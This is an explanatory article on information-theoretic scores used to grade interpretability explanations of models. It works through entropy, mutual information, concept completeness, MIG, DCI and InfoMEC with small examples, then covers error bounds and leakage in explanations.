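# What Information-Theoretic Completeness Scores Certify about Explanations of Model Behavior

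## What does it mean to score an explanation in bits?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes in terms a person can follow, such as a short list of concepts, a set of internal features, or a paragraph of text. Some methods for grading these explanations use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. They measure how much an explanation reduces uncertainty about a target, which may be the model's output or a known property of the data, such as the shape of an object in a picture or the sentiment of a review. The reduction is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

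Readers mostly see these scores as percentages. If someone reports that an explanation captures 99% of a model's behavior, what can a reader conclude?

A case from late 2026 shows why this isn't obvious. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on 5.1 million diagnoses from the UK Biobank health study, then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break down its internal states. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers inside it at a given step, as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Here the SAE rewrote each layer's 256 numbers using a set of 4,096 features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training objective, which rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations and a small number of active features.

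The reconstructions in Antal and colleagues' study explain over 99.7% of the variance in the hidden states and preserve the model's top prediction at over 98% of the positions tested. But when the team fitted the SAE three times to the same transformer, only 53% of the features with enough data to compare appeared in at least two fits, and the rest appeared in just one.

The three figures are compatible because they measure different things, and none of them is in bits. Another common percentage, "loss recovered", measures something else. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula. The paper replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how well the language model still predicts text. A score of 1 means it predicts as well as the original model, and 0 means it does no better than when those activations are all set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer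 severely disrupts the model, so a score of 0 corresponds to very poor prediction.

### Entropy and mutual information

Take a model that reads film reviews and answers yes (positive) or no (negative), each on half of the reviews. Someone who has to guess its answer without seeing the review faces exactly one bit of uncertainty. This is the entropy of the output Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Two answers with probability ½ each give 1 bit. A model that answered yes 90% of the time would have an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its answers are easier to guess.

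Now suppose someone explains the model by saying that it answers no when the review contains a complaint. The explanation variable, E, has two values, complaint and no complaint. The counts for 1,000 reviews are as follows.

| | Model answers no | Model answers yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | 450 | 50 |
| No complaint | 50 | 450 |

The conditional entropy H(Y|E) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows E. In both rows the answers split 90 to 10, so 0.47 bits remain. The mutual information is the difference:

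I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Dividing by H(Y) gives the normalized score I(E;Y)/H(Y), which runs from 0 (E gives no information about Y) to 1 (no uncertainty about Y remains). Here it is 0.53.

The explanation predicts the model correctly 90% of the time but scores 53%, because accuracy and information are different scales. Coin flipping predicts this model with 50% accuracy but gives zero bits of information about its answers. The score also depends on the model's entropy, because we divide the bits by it. An explanation worth 0.4 bits covers 40% of the balanced model's entropy, but about 85% of the entropy of the lopsided model that nearly always answers yes.

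Researchers currently use the normalized score, and real values can be far below 99%. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that highlight the words most important to a language model's answer. They tested how well the five strongest highlights reveal whether the model took its answer from a supplied passage or from memory. When the passage contradicted what the model remembered, the best method, which blanks out one word at a time, removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty in half of the combinations of model and dataset. Two popular methods, one based on gradients and one on attention weights, removed about 9%. Sun and colleagues also warn that the score doesn't penalize complexity and overfits easily, so they report a second measure that does penalize complexity.

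By the data processing inequality, later processing cannot increase mutual information with the original. Suppose a layer's activations go into an SAE, and a language model then turns the SAE's features into text. At each step, the information about the model's output can only stay the same or fall. The same holds for any other target, including the input.

The law applies only if each step works from the previous step alone. In Antal and colleagues' pipeline, a language model wrote its descriptions from cards that listed activations along with clinical context and effects on the model's predictions, so the descriptions could contain facts that the activations did not. The law also counts information without considering how hard it is to extract. An SAE adds no bits to the activations and nearly always loses some. Its appeal is that the remaining bits may be easier for a person to read.

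### Three things to compare

Mutual information accepts any two variables, and researchers have put three quite different pairs into it.

The film-review example compares an explanation with a model's output, so a high score means that someone with only the explanation could, in principle, predict most of what the model does. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, goes further in its online catalogue of metrics for explanations. Its entry for this score argues that because I(E;Y) equals I(Y;E), a high value indicates that the explanation is both correct and complete. But a high I(E;Y) doesn't show that the explanation is correct. Suppose the explanation above also claimed that the model uses the phase of the moon on the day the review came out. The moon's phase is unrelated to the model's answers and to complaints, so the mutual information would stay at 0.53 bits even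 though the explanation now contained a false claim.

When the score instead measures the information an explanation shares with the input, lower is better. By the measure just described, a complete copy of the input is a perfect explanation of any deterministic model, because the output follows entirely from it, but the copy doesn't help anyone understand the model. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) therefore proposes tracking two numbers. The first is the information that the features used in an explanation share with the target, which should stay high (fidelity). The second is the information those features share with the raw input. A low value here marks a simpler and broader explanation, since many inputs get the same description. DFKI's catalogue also treats the input score as a measure of parsimony.

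Their test case was a decision tree that uses ten measurements of the writing to identify which of 12 copyists copied a passage of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript. They gave an explanation method three versions of the measurements.

| Version of the measurements | Information shared with the input | Information shared with the tree's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 8.80 | 0.49 |
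| Three overwritten at random | 3.70 | 0.51 |
| Sorted into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Sorting the measurements into ranges removed nearly 90% of the detail but only about a sixth of the information about the output, a trade-off the two numbers are meant to show. In the middle row, where measurements were overwritten at random, the estimate is 0.02 higher than for the unchanged data. Random overwriting cannot add information about the tree's output, so the extra 0.02 has to be estimation error. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez reasonably treat the two values as comparable, but they also show that the average can hide a wrong explanation. In the one passage they examined closely, the overwriting had changed a measurement that the tree relied on, which made the explanation wrong.

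The remaining comparison, between a representation and known factors, comes instead from research on disentangled representations, which started from the idea that a model learning from unlabeled data should separate the underlying causes of its data. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, give the example of face images, where a disentangled representation might have separate dimensions for face size, hairstyle and eye color. The known properties are the factors, and each coordinate of the learned representation is a code. In an SAE, the codes are the features. They observe that people had mostly judged such representations by looking at pictures. To score them numerically, they needed to know the factors exactly, so they rendered 200,000 images of a teapot by varying five factors: two viewing angles and three color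 values.

Nobody has such a list of settings for ordinary text. Researchers instead label some property, such as the part of speech of each word, and train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the approach critically. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a boom in this work between 2016 and 2019 that produced a rich catalogue of the information activations contain. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information. A network could encode a factor perfectly and never use it, and a comparison between codes and factors would not reveal this because it leaves out the model's output.

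### The meanings of "completeness"

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted explanation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups in *Unifying VXAI*, the review behind DFKI's catalogue. They found neither consistent vocabulary nor agreement on which metrics to use. "Completeness" is among the least consistently used terms.

In one sense, an explanation is complete if it contains enough information to recover the model's output. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start from a set of concepts, each a direction in the network's activations, and score every input by how close it lies to each one. The set is complete if those scores are a sufficient statistic for the prediction, meaning that the rest of the activations add nothing to the prediction once the scores are known. They measure this with accuracy rather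 than bits, but the same idea applies directly to a score in bits.

They illustrate it with a model whose input is a row of independent coin flips and whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. An observer who knows every flip except one can predict the output no better than chance, so the score is 0. Learning the last flip raises the score to 1. Sufficiency is therefore a property of a whole set of concepts, and there may be no sensible way to divide it among them. In a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar use this to criticize an older test that checks only whether a concept is related to a prediction. Several concepts can each be mildly related to the prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered.

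The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a complete, or sufficient, explanation may still contain redundant variables. It tests completeness by replacing everything outside the explanation with values from a baseline distribution.

Eastwood and Williams use "completeness" differently. In their DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), it is the degree to which a single code captures each factor. It is 1 if only one code helps to predict the factor and 0 if all codes contribute equally. Compactness is a better name for this and has precedent in Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), who list the aspects of disentanglement as modularity, compactness and explicitness.

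An explanation can lose all of its compactness without losing any sufficiency. In the film review example, a single feature that fires on every review the model rejects, and on no others, carries the full bit and is perfectly compact. If that feature is split into ten, each firing on a different tenth of the rejected reviews, any one of them alone carries about 0.05 bits. Together they still carry the full bit, because the model rejects a review exactly when one of the ten fires. Sufficiency is therefore unchanged, but compactness drops from 1 to 0 if those ten are the only codes, or to 0.75 in a dictionary of 10,000, because the DCI score measures the spread relative to the number of codes available.

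SAE researchers call this feature splitting, and it happens in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but they found no such feature. Each one was active on only some of the prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature is no evidence that the information is missing, since other features may be carrying it.

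More compact codes can also predict less accurately. In the teapot experiment, Eastwood and Williams compared several image models using a flexible predictor (a random forest). InfoGAN's codes were the most compact, scoring 0.87 against 0.75 for a standard variational autoencoder, another kind of image model. But the autoencoder's codes predicted the factors better, with an error of 0.09 against 0.13. Low compactness isn't always a fault, either. One of the teapot's viewing angles runs around a full circle, which a single code with the usual assumptions can't represent accurately. Some of the learned codes resembled the sine and cosine of the angle instead, which is a sensible way to store it but lowers the compactness score.

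A third meaning of completeness is unrelated to the first two. Feature attribution methods divide a single output among the parts of the input, such as pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines completeness as the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its output on a neutral baseline, such as a black image. If the model gives 0.9 for the picture and 0 for the black image, the pixel scores have to sum to 0.9. Many different ways of dividing up the 0.9 satisfy this rule, which doesn't involve entropy or mutual information. The rule is still standard, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among the axioms for such methods.

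Circuit analysis looks for the small part of a network responsible for a given behavior, and in some of this work a lower completeness score is better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the model's original probability for the right answer that remains after researchers switch the circuit off. If the circuit contains everything relevant, none should remain, so a perfect score is 0. The paper's example circuit of 11 neurons scores 0.2. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also aims for low completeness. Ameisen and colleagues, who also study circuits, use a completeness score on which higher is better. It measures how much of the influence in their diagram of a computation passes through features they can inspect rather than through the leftover error of their reconstruction. One of their diagrams scores 0.80. That score and the 0.2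 are both fairly good, but they measure different things.

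## How are the main scores computed?

Concept completeness and the mutual information between explanation and output measure how well an explanation recovers the model's behavior. MIG, DCI and InfoMEC instead compare a representation with known factors. These three scores can differ widely between representations that contain the same information.

### Concept completeness

Yeh and colleagues compute their score like this:

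1. Split the network at a chosen layer. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part turns those activations into a prediction.
2. Cut the input into pieces, such as patches of an image or runs of ten words. Measure how closely each piece's activations point in the direction of each concept, and replace weak matches with zero. After rescaling, these numbers are the concept scores.
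3. Train a map, g, that turns the concept scores back into activations. Feed the result into the second part of the network and count how often the prediction matches the true label.
4. Rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the original model scores 1.

As a formula:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the best accuracy any map g can reach. In practice, g is a small neural network with 500 hidden units, so a published score may be lower than the true maximum.

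In their test on film reviews, the model was right 90% of the time, and four concepts together had a completeness score of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, predictions from the concepts alone must have been right about 88.8% of the time. The 0.03 shortfall in the score therefore corresponds to roughly one more wrong prediction per hundred reviews.

Accuracy is only a proxy for information here. It depends only on the top answer, so a set of concepts that reproduces every top answer but none of the model's confidence still scores 1. Measuring accuracy against the true labels also matters, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. If the model and its reconstruction from concepts are each right on 90% of reviews but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of the reviews,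 yet the score is still 1. The score can also exceed 1 if the map g corrects some of the model's errors.

Kůr and colleagues instead define the error against the model's own outputs, and they allow any final stage to replace the original second part of the network. Yeh and colleagues kept the original second part because they wanted the score to reflect the model under study, and because training g alone takes less compute. Keeping it may add little error. When Kůr and colleagues tested an image classifier, newly trained final stages reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with rebuilding the activations and passing them to the original second part.

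Yeh and colleagues also use completeness as a target. Their search adjusts the concept directions and g together to predict the labels as well as possible, with an extra term that keeps each concept coherent. The search is therefore built to produce a high score, which doesn't guarantee that people can understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if people can't, the model may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

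They divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each concept's share is the amount it raises the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the concepts. In their coin-flip model, where the output depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even, only the last flip added raises the score. Each of the m flips is last equally often, so each gets 1/m. This division is fair, but 1/m doesn't measure what a flip reveals by itself, because a single flip reveals nothing about the output. The shares should also add up to the total score, but the four published for the film reviews add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97.

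### Mutual information with the output

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure information directly with I(Z;Y), where Z stands for the features an explanation uses and Y for the target. The score evaluates only these features, not the method that builds an explanation from them. They compare the features to an alphabet and the method to a grammar.

Under their definition, Y can be the true class labels, but the score would then describe the data rather than the model. In the test on the Avila Bible, they used the decision tree's predictions as Y, which is the right choice for explaining a model.

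The estimates are not divided by the entropy of Y, H(Y), so a single value is hard to interpret without a comparison. In this case, the unchanged measurements fully determine the tree's output, so the estimate for them, 0.49, is also an estimate of H(Y).

In that test, a higher value didn't mean a better explanation. The sorted measurements scored lower than the randomly overwritten ones, but the explanation built from the sorted measurements was closer to the tree's real rules. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore warn that the value may not reflect how inaccurate an explanation is.

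### Four ways to store two bits

The remaining scores are easier to follow on a small example. Suppose every picture in a dataset shows one object, which is either a square or a circle and either blue or yellow, and all four combinations are equally common. Shape (S) and color (C) are then two independent fair bits. A network could store them in any of these ways:

- **Separate:** one code holds S and another holds C.
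- **Merged:** one code has four values, one for each combination, and a second code never changes.
- **Masked:** one code holds S and the other holds S xor C, which is 0 for a blue square or a yellow circle and 1 for a blue circle or a yellow square.
- **Duplicated:** two codes both hold S and a third holds C.

All four representations contain both bits, so their normalized mutual information with the output is 1 for any model whose output depends only on shape and color. Concept completeness is also 1 if g is flexible enough to undo the xor.

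According to *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020), several scores for factors, including MIG and DCI, first build a matrix relating every code to every factor and then reduce it to a single number. When the matrix uses mutual information, its entries are as follows.

| Representation | Bits about shape in each code | Bits about color in each code |
| --- | --- | --- |
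| Separate (S, C) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Merged (both, constant) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Masked (S, S xor C) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Duplicated (S, S, C) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The masked row shows no color information, although the representation contains the full color bit. Suppose someone learns only that S xor C is 1. The object is equally likely to be a blue circle or a yellow square, so both colors remain equally likely. Learning only that the object is a circle doesn't help with color either, but someone who learns both facts knows that it is blue. Thus I(S;C) = 0 and I(S xor C;C) = 0, but the two codes together carry 1 bit about C. A matrix that pairs one code with one factor has no entry for what two codes reveal jointly.

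### The mutual information gap

Many earlier scores for disentanglement required training a classifier, and the result could depend on how researchers set it up. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed MIG as a score without a classifier. For each factor, take the code with the most information about it and subtract the information in the runner-up. Divide by the factor's entropy, then average over the K factors:

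MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎;vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎;vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Here vₖ is a factor, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two codes most informative about it. Dividing by the entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula is still in use. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, applies it after sorting each code's values into 20 bins.

The separate representation has a gap of 1 for shape and 1 for color, so its MIG is 1. The duplicated representation has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0 for shape and 1 for color, so its MIG is 0.5.

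The score subtracts the runner-up because simply averaging the highest values would mislead in two cases that Chen and colleagues give. With duplication, the average would be a perfect 1 for the duplicated representation, even though its second shape code is unnecessary. With rotation, every code is a mixture of factors. Suppose the codes are S + C and S − C, with each bit written as 0 or 1. When S + C is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, it reveals both bits, and when it is 1 it reveals neither. It therefore carries half a bit about shape and half a bit about color, and so does S − C. The average of the highest values is 0.5, which looks like partial success, but the gap is 0 because neither code stands out for either factor.

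The subtraction has its own drawback, because 1 − 1 and 0 − 0 both give 0. The masked representation has a gap of 1 for shape and 0 for color, because no single code reveals anything about color. Its MIG is therefore 0.5, the same as that of the duplicated representation, which has a spare copy of a factor.

This ambiguity affects the results of *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which used MIG to test whether SAE features line up with relations such as a person's birth city in the language model GPT-2. The standard SAE scored exactly 0.000 on all six relations in the simpler task. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training, which doesn't encourage any feature to capture one relation exclusively. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the zeros alone whether several features each carried a relation or none did. Yang and colleagues also report that their own method improves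 MIG by a factor of between nine and infinity, where infinity means that the starting score was zero.

The merged representation gets a MIG of 1, the same as the separate one, because each factor has only one informative code and the formula doesn't require that code to be different for each factor. The merged representation therefore has the largest possible gap even though it isn't disentangled at all, whereas *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on training robots, calls a large gap "the signature of disentanglement".

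Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, show that MIG can even rank two imperfect representations in the wrong order. In their example, one code predicts both shape and color with 75% accuracy, and the other is noise. Replacing the noise with a code that predicts shape with 70% accuracy is a step toward giving each factor its own code. But if the new code is unrelated to color, MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 because a second code now also predicts shape. They propose assigning all factors to codes at once, with no code used twice.

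### DCI

Eastwood and Williams measure how far a representation is from an ideal in which one code represents each factor and each code represents at most one factor. They score separately how much factors are spread across several codes and how much codes combine several factors. They add a third score for whether the representation contains the information about the factors at all.

The first step is to train a predictor for each factor, using all the codes at once. Each predictor gives R_ij, the importance of code i for predicting factor j. Two kinds of predictor were tried. For lasso, a linear method that favors using few codes, the importance is the size of a code's weight. For a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, it reflects how often the trees split cases on that code.

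Disentanglement is a score for codes. Divide each code's importances by their total to get shares P_ij, then compute

D_i = 1 − H(P_i)

where H is the entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base K (the number of factors) so that its maximum is 1. A code that matters for only one factor gets 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them gets 0. The overall score is an average in which each code's weight, ρ_i, is its share of all the importance in the matrix. Codes that predict nothing therefore hardly count.

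Compactness uses the same calculation with codes and factors swapped. Each factor's score is 1 minus the entropy of the codes' shares of their total importance for that factor, with logarithms now to base L (the number of codes).

Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors, so in the original version lower is better. The score depends heavily on the predictor. With lasso, the error on the teapot images was 0.23 for InfoGAN's codes and 0.37 for those of the standard variational autoencoder. With the random forest, the autoencoder's codes had the smaller error, so they contained the information, but not in a form that a linear method could use.

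Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, later reversed the informativeness scale so that 1 is best. They also use an example to show why the three scores need to be separate. If every code is a linear mixture of the factors, a linear predictor can recover the factors perfectly even when disentanglement is 0. This happens with the codes S + C and S − C, because half their sum is the shape bit and half their difference is the color bit, so both codes matter equally for both factors.

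The entropy formulas work with any measure of importance. Using the mutual information from the matrix above, and weighting each factor's compactness by the total information in its column, gives these results:

| Representation | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI compactness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Masked | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |

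The separate representation is the ideal, so all its scores are 1. In the merged representation, the informative code carries 1 bit of information about each factor. Its shares are ½ and ½, so their entropy is 1. The constant code has no weight, so disentanglement is 0. Compactness is still 1 because each factor depends on only one code.

The duplicated representation has perfect disentanglement because each code holds only one factor. Its compactness is lower because the shares for shape are ½, ½ and 0. Their entropy in base 3 is 0.63, so shape scores 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, while color scores 1. Shape accounts for two of the three bits in the matrix, so the weighted average is ⅔ × 0.37 + ⅓ × 1, or about 0.58. Weighting the two factors equally, as Eastwood and colleagues do, would give 0.68.

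The masked representation's perfect disentanglement and compactness scores are the most misleading entries in the table. The code S xor C by itself has no information about either factor, so it gets no weight in disentanglement. Color has nothing in its column, so it gets no weight in compactness. Both scores are perfect because they cover only the shape code. With equal weights, compactness would be undefined, because color's shares would be 0 divided by 0.

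The original DCI method can do better here because it trains each predictor on all the codes together. A decision tree that splits on S and then on S xor C predicts color perfectly. If the two codes are equally important for predicting color, disentanglement falls to about 0.31 and compactness to 0.5. Lasso would not help, since no weighted sum of S and S xor C predicts color better than guessing.

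A masked copy of a factor can also go undetected in a representation that looks ideal. If S xor C is added to the separate representation as a third code, all three columns of the table stay at 1 with mutual information as the importance measure. But the shape can now be worked out from the other two codes. Mahon and colleagues designed a test for such cases, called neuron knockout. They train one network to predict a factor from all the codes and another to predict it without the code assigned to that factor, then compare the accuracies. For shape, accuracy drops from 100% to 50% in the plain separate representation but stays at 100% when the extra code is added.

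### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, built InfoMEC to measure all three properties using information theory. They objected to DCI's random forests, which are slow to train on large representations and sensitive to settings such as tree depth. They also found the name "mutual information gap" ambiguous, because it doesn't indicate that the score measures only compactness. The merged representation gets a perfect MIG score because its fault is a lack of modularity, which MIG doesn't measure.

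InfoMEC has three parts. InfoM measures modularity, which is called disentanglement in DCI. InfoE measures explicitness, meaning how simply the codes represent each factor. InfoC measures compactness. Hsu and colleagues rank them in that order of importance.

For InfoM, they compute the mutual information between each code and each factor, divide it by the factor's entropy, and remove codes that barely vary. For each remaining code, they divide its largest value by the sum of its values. A code that informs about one factor gets 1, and a code that informs equally about all n factors gets 1/n. After averaging this ratio over the codes, they rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

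InfoM = (average ratio − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

InfoC is the same calculation by factor, with n as the number of remaining codes.

They prefer a ratio to a gap because a gap ignores every value below the second-highest. If one code's normalized information about four factors is 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0, and another's is 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the gap is 0.2 for both. The ratios are 0.63 and 0.36, and the lower ratio correctly indicates that the second code is more mixed.

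InfoE uses a variant of mutual information that counts only the information a given type of predictor can extract. Hsu and colleagues allow only linear models. For each factor, they fit the best linear model using all the codes and compare its loss with that of a model that has no access to the codes. The factor's score is the fraction by which the codes reduce the loss, and InfoE is the average score over all factors. For a factor measured on a continuous scale, the score equals R², the share of variance explained.

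On the four representations, InfoMEC gives the following:

| Representation | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | 0 | depends on how the code numbers the combinations | undefined |
| Masked | undefined | 0.5 | undefined |
| Duplicated | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

The duplicated representation illustrates a limit that Hsu and colleagues mention: with more active codes than factors, modularity and compactness can't both be perfect.

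The undefined entries are all 0 divided by 0. Removing the constant code from the merged representation leaves one code, and the rescaling for InfoC is undefined when n = 1. In the masked representation, S xor C stays in the calculation because it varies as much as any other code, but its ratio is undefined because it has no information about either factor. Estimates from real data are seldom exactly zero, so software would usually print a number, which would be one estimation error divided by another.

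InfoM and InfoC compare only one code with one factor at a time. Hsu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it avoids training a large predictor, but it also prevents both scores from detecting a masked factor. InfoE does indicate a problem, because a linear model predicts shape perfectly from the masked codes but can't predict color at all. Its value is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. A representation that had discarded the color bit would also get 0.5, so a low InfoE can mean either that information is missing or that it is hard to extract.

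Information that a linear model can use also doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Combining the two masked codes with another xor recovers C, which turns the masked representation into the separate one. This leaves the representation's mutual information with shape and color unchanged but raises InfoE from 0.5 to 1.

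## What follows from a perfect or near-perfect score?

Suppose we knew the normalized score I(E;Y)/H(Y) exactly, with no error from a limited sample. If it is 1, then I(E;Y) = H(Y), and the remaining uncertainty H(Y|E) is 0. That remainder is an average over everything the explanation might say:

H(Y|E) = Σ p(e) H(Y|E = e)

Entropy is never negative, so its average can be 0 only if every explanation that occurs leaves no uncertainty about the output. Each such explanation then corresponds to exactly one output, so a lookup table from explanations to outputs reproduces the model's answers with probability 1.

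This holds only for the distribution of inputs in the test. The table has no entry for an explanation that did not occur in the test, and very rare inputs hardly affect an average.

### From bits to errors

A score just below 1 also implies something definite. Call any rule for guessing the output from the explanation a decoder. The best decoder picks the most probable output for each explanation. If the model answers yes or no, and the less probable answer has probability q after a given explanation, the decoder is wrong with probability q. The uncertainty at that point is

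h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This curve rises from 0 bits at q = 0 to 1 bit at q = ½, and it bulges upward, so it never falls below the straight line 2q that joins those two points. Hence q is at most h(q)/2. Averaging over all explanations gives the bound:

error of the best decoder ≤ H(Y|E)/2

The bound also holds for more than two possible outputs. If the most probable output has a probability m of at least ½, merging all the others into one cannot raise the entropy, so the bound follows from the yes/no case. If m is below ½, the entropy is at least log₂(1/m), which is more than 2(1 − m), twice the decoder's error.

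If a model answers yes and no equally often, its output has one bit of entropy, so a score of 0.99 leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the output once the explanation is known. The best decoder, which predicts the output from the explanation, is then wrong on at least about 0.09% and at most 0.5% of inputs. Both limits follow from the concavity of the binary entropy function.

| Score | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
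| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.53 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.007% | 0.05% |

For a given score, the error is lowest when every explanation leaves the same amount of doubt. The film-review explanation with a score of 0.53 is an example, because the guess is wrong 10% of the time whether or not there is a complaint. The error is highest when all the doubt falls on a few inputs. At a score of 0.99, the explanation might determine the answer for 99% of the inputs and leave both answers equally likely for the other 1%.

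A normalized score alone isn't enough to bound the error, because the bound depends on how many bits of output entropy remain unexplained. A model that chooses among 1,024 equally common answers has an output entropy, H(Y), of 10 bits. A score of 0.99 then leaves 0.1 bits, and the error can be as high as 5%. Anyone who publishes a normalized score should therefore also report H(Y).

A high score establishes only this bound, which applies to a decoder that knows every probability and has unlimited time to compute. A person who reads the same explanation may do far worse.

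### Useless explanations that score 1

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, worked out the accuracy inside the concept completeness score for the simplest case, a single yes/no concept and a yes/no model. They use the model's own output as the target. Writing yes as +1 and no as −1, they get

accuracy = ½ + ½ Σ |average output when the concept is c| × P(c)

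where the sum runs over the two values of the concept. In the film-review example, the average output is −0.8 with a complaint and +0.8 without one, which gives the familiar 90%. The formula takes absolute values, so a concept that always equals the model's answer gets an accuracy of 1, and so does a concept that always equals the opposite.

A copy of the answer therefore gets a perfect score, although it explains nothing. The raw input to a deterministic model also gets a perfect score, as we saw earlier, and for the same reason so does the full set of activations at any layer that the whole computation passes through.

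Encrypting an explanation with a fixed key makes it unreadable but doesn't change its score. By the data processing inequality, neither encrypting nor decrypting the text can add information about the model's output, so both versions contain the same amount.

In practice, a decoder of limited power may fail to undo the scrambling, which lowers the measured score. But what a small neural network can decode easily may still be hard for a person to understand. For example, a model's later layers can easily use its activations, though people can't read them.

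Intelligibility therefore needs its own constraint. Yeh and colleagues add a coherence term to their concept search. It rewards each concept for lying close to its nearest neighbors among the pieces of the training data, and it penalizes concepts for resembling one another. The number of neighbors is half the average class size. A person can probably name a concept if its closest image patches all show, say, animal heads, so the term is a reasonable proxy for intelligibility. But it guides only the search and isn't part of the completeness score.

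Another option is to restrict what an explanation may consist of. Many methods must select parts of the input, such as words in a sentence or atoms in a molecule. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show that whether any sufficient explanation exists under such a restriction depends on both the classifier and the rule for which parts a method may select. They also derive an upper limit on sufficiency for each task. Full sufficiency was unattainable on most of the language, protein and molecule datasets they tested. A score of 0.8 might therefore be the best possible on one task but a poor result on another with a higher limit.

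### Leakage

Even when its form is restricted, an explanation can pass on the answer indirectly, which is called leakage. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example in which a method explains a diagnosis by selecting one fact about the patient. It selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when a common cold is likely. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the method can infer the diagnosis from which fact was selected, so the explanation predicts the label as accurately as the full medical record does.

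Such an explanation informs its reader through the values it shows and through the choice of which values to show. Puli and colleagues define leakage, which they call encoding, in terms of that choice. An explanation leaks if knowing that the method selected these inputs helps to predict the label even when their values are already known.

In one of their constructed examples, the input is three independent fair bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. The method shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who sees "a = 1" and knows the method can infer that c is 1, even though the explanation doesn't show c, so the explanation carries 0.53 bits about the label, as much as the whole input. Someone who sees only the value of a, without knowing why the method picked it, can't infer c. They can predict the label correctly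 70% of the time and have only 0.12 bits about it.

Leakage also occurs in trained systems. Puli and colleagues cite earlier work on handwritten digits in which some methods learned to select a single black background pixel, whose position predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

They prove that several common tests miss the problem. Two of them, ROAR and FRESH, check whether the inputs left out of the explanation still predict the label. In the three-bit example, those inputs alone don't help predict the label, so both tests give the leaking explanation the best possible score. A third, EVAL-X, measures how well the values alone predict the label. Its top-scoring explanation never leaks if the method may select any number of inputs. But if the method may select only one, as methods built for human readers often must, EVAL-X ranks the leaking explanation above one that always shows c.

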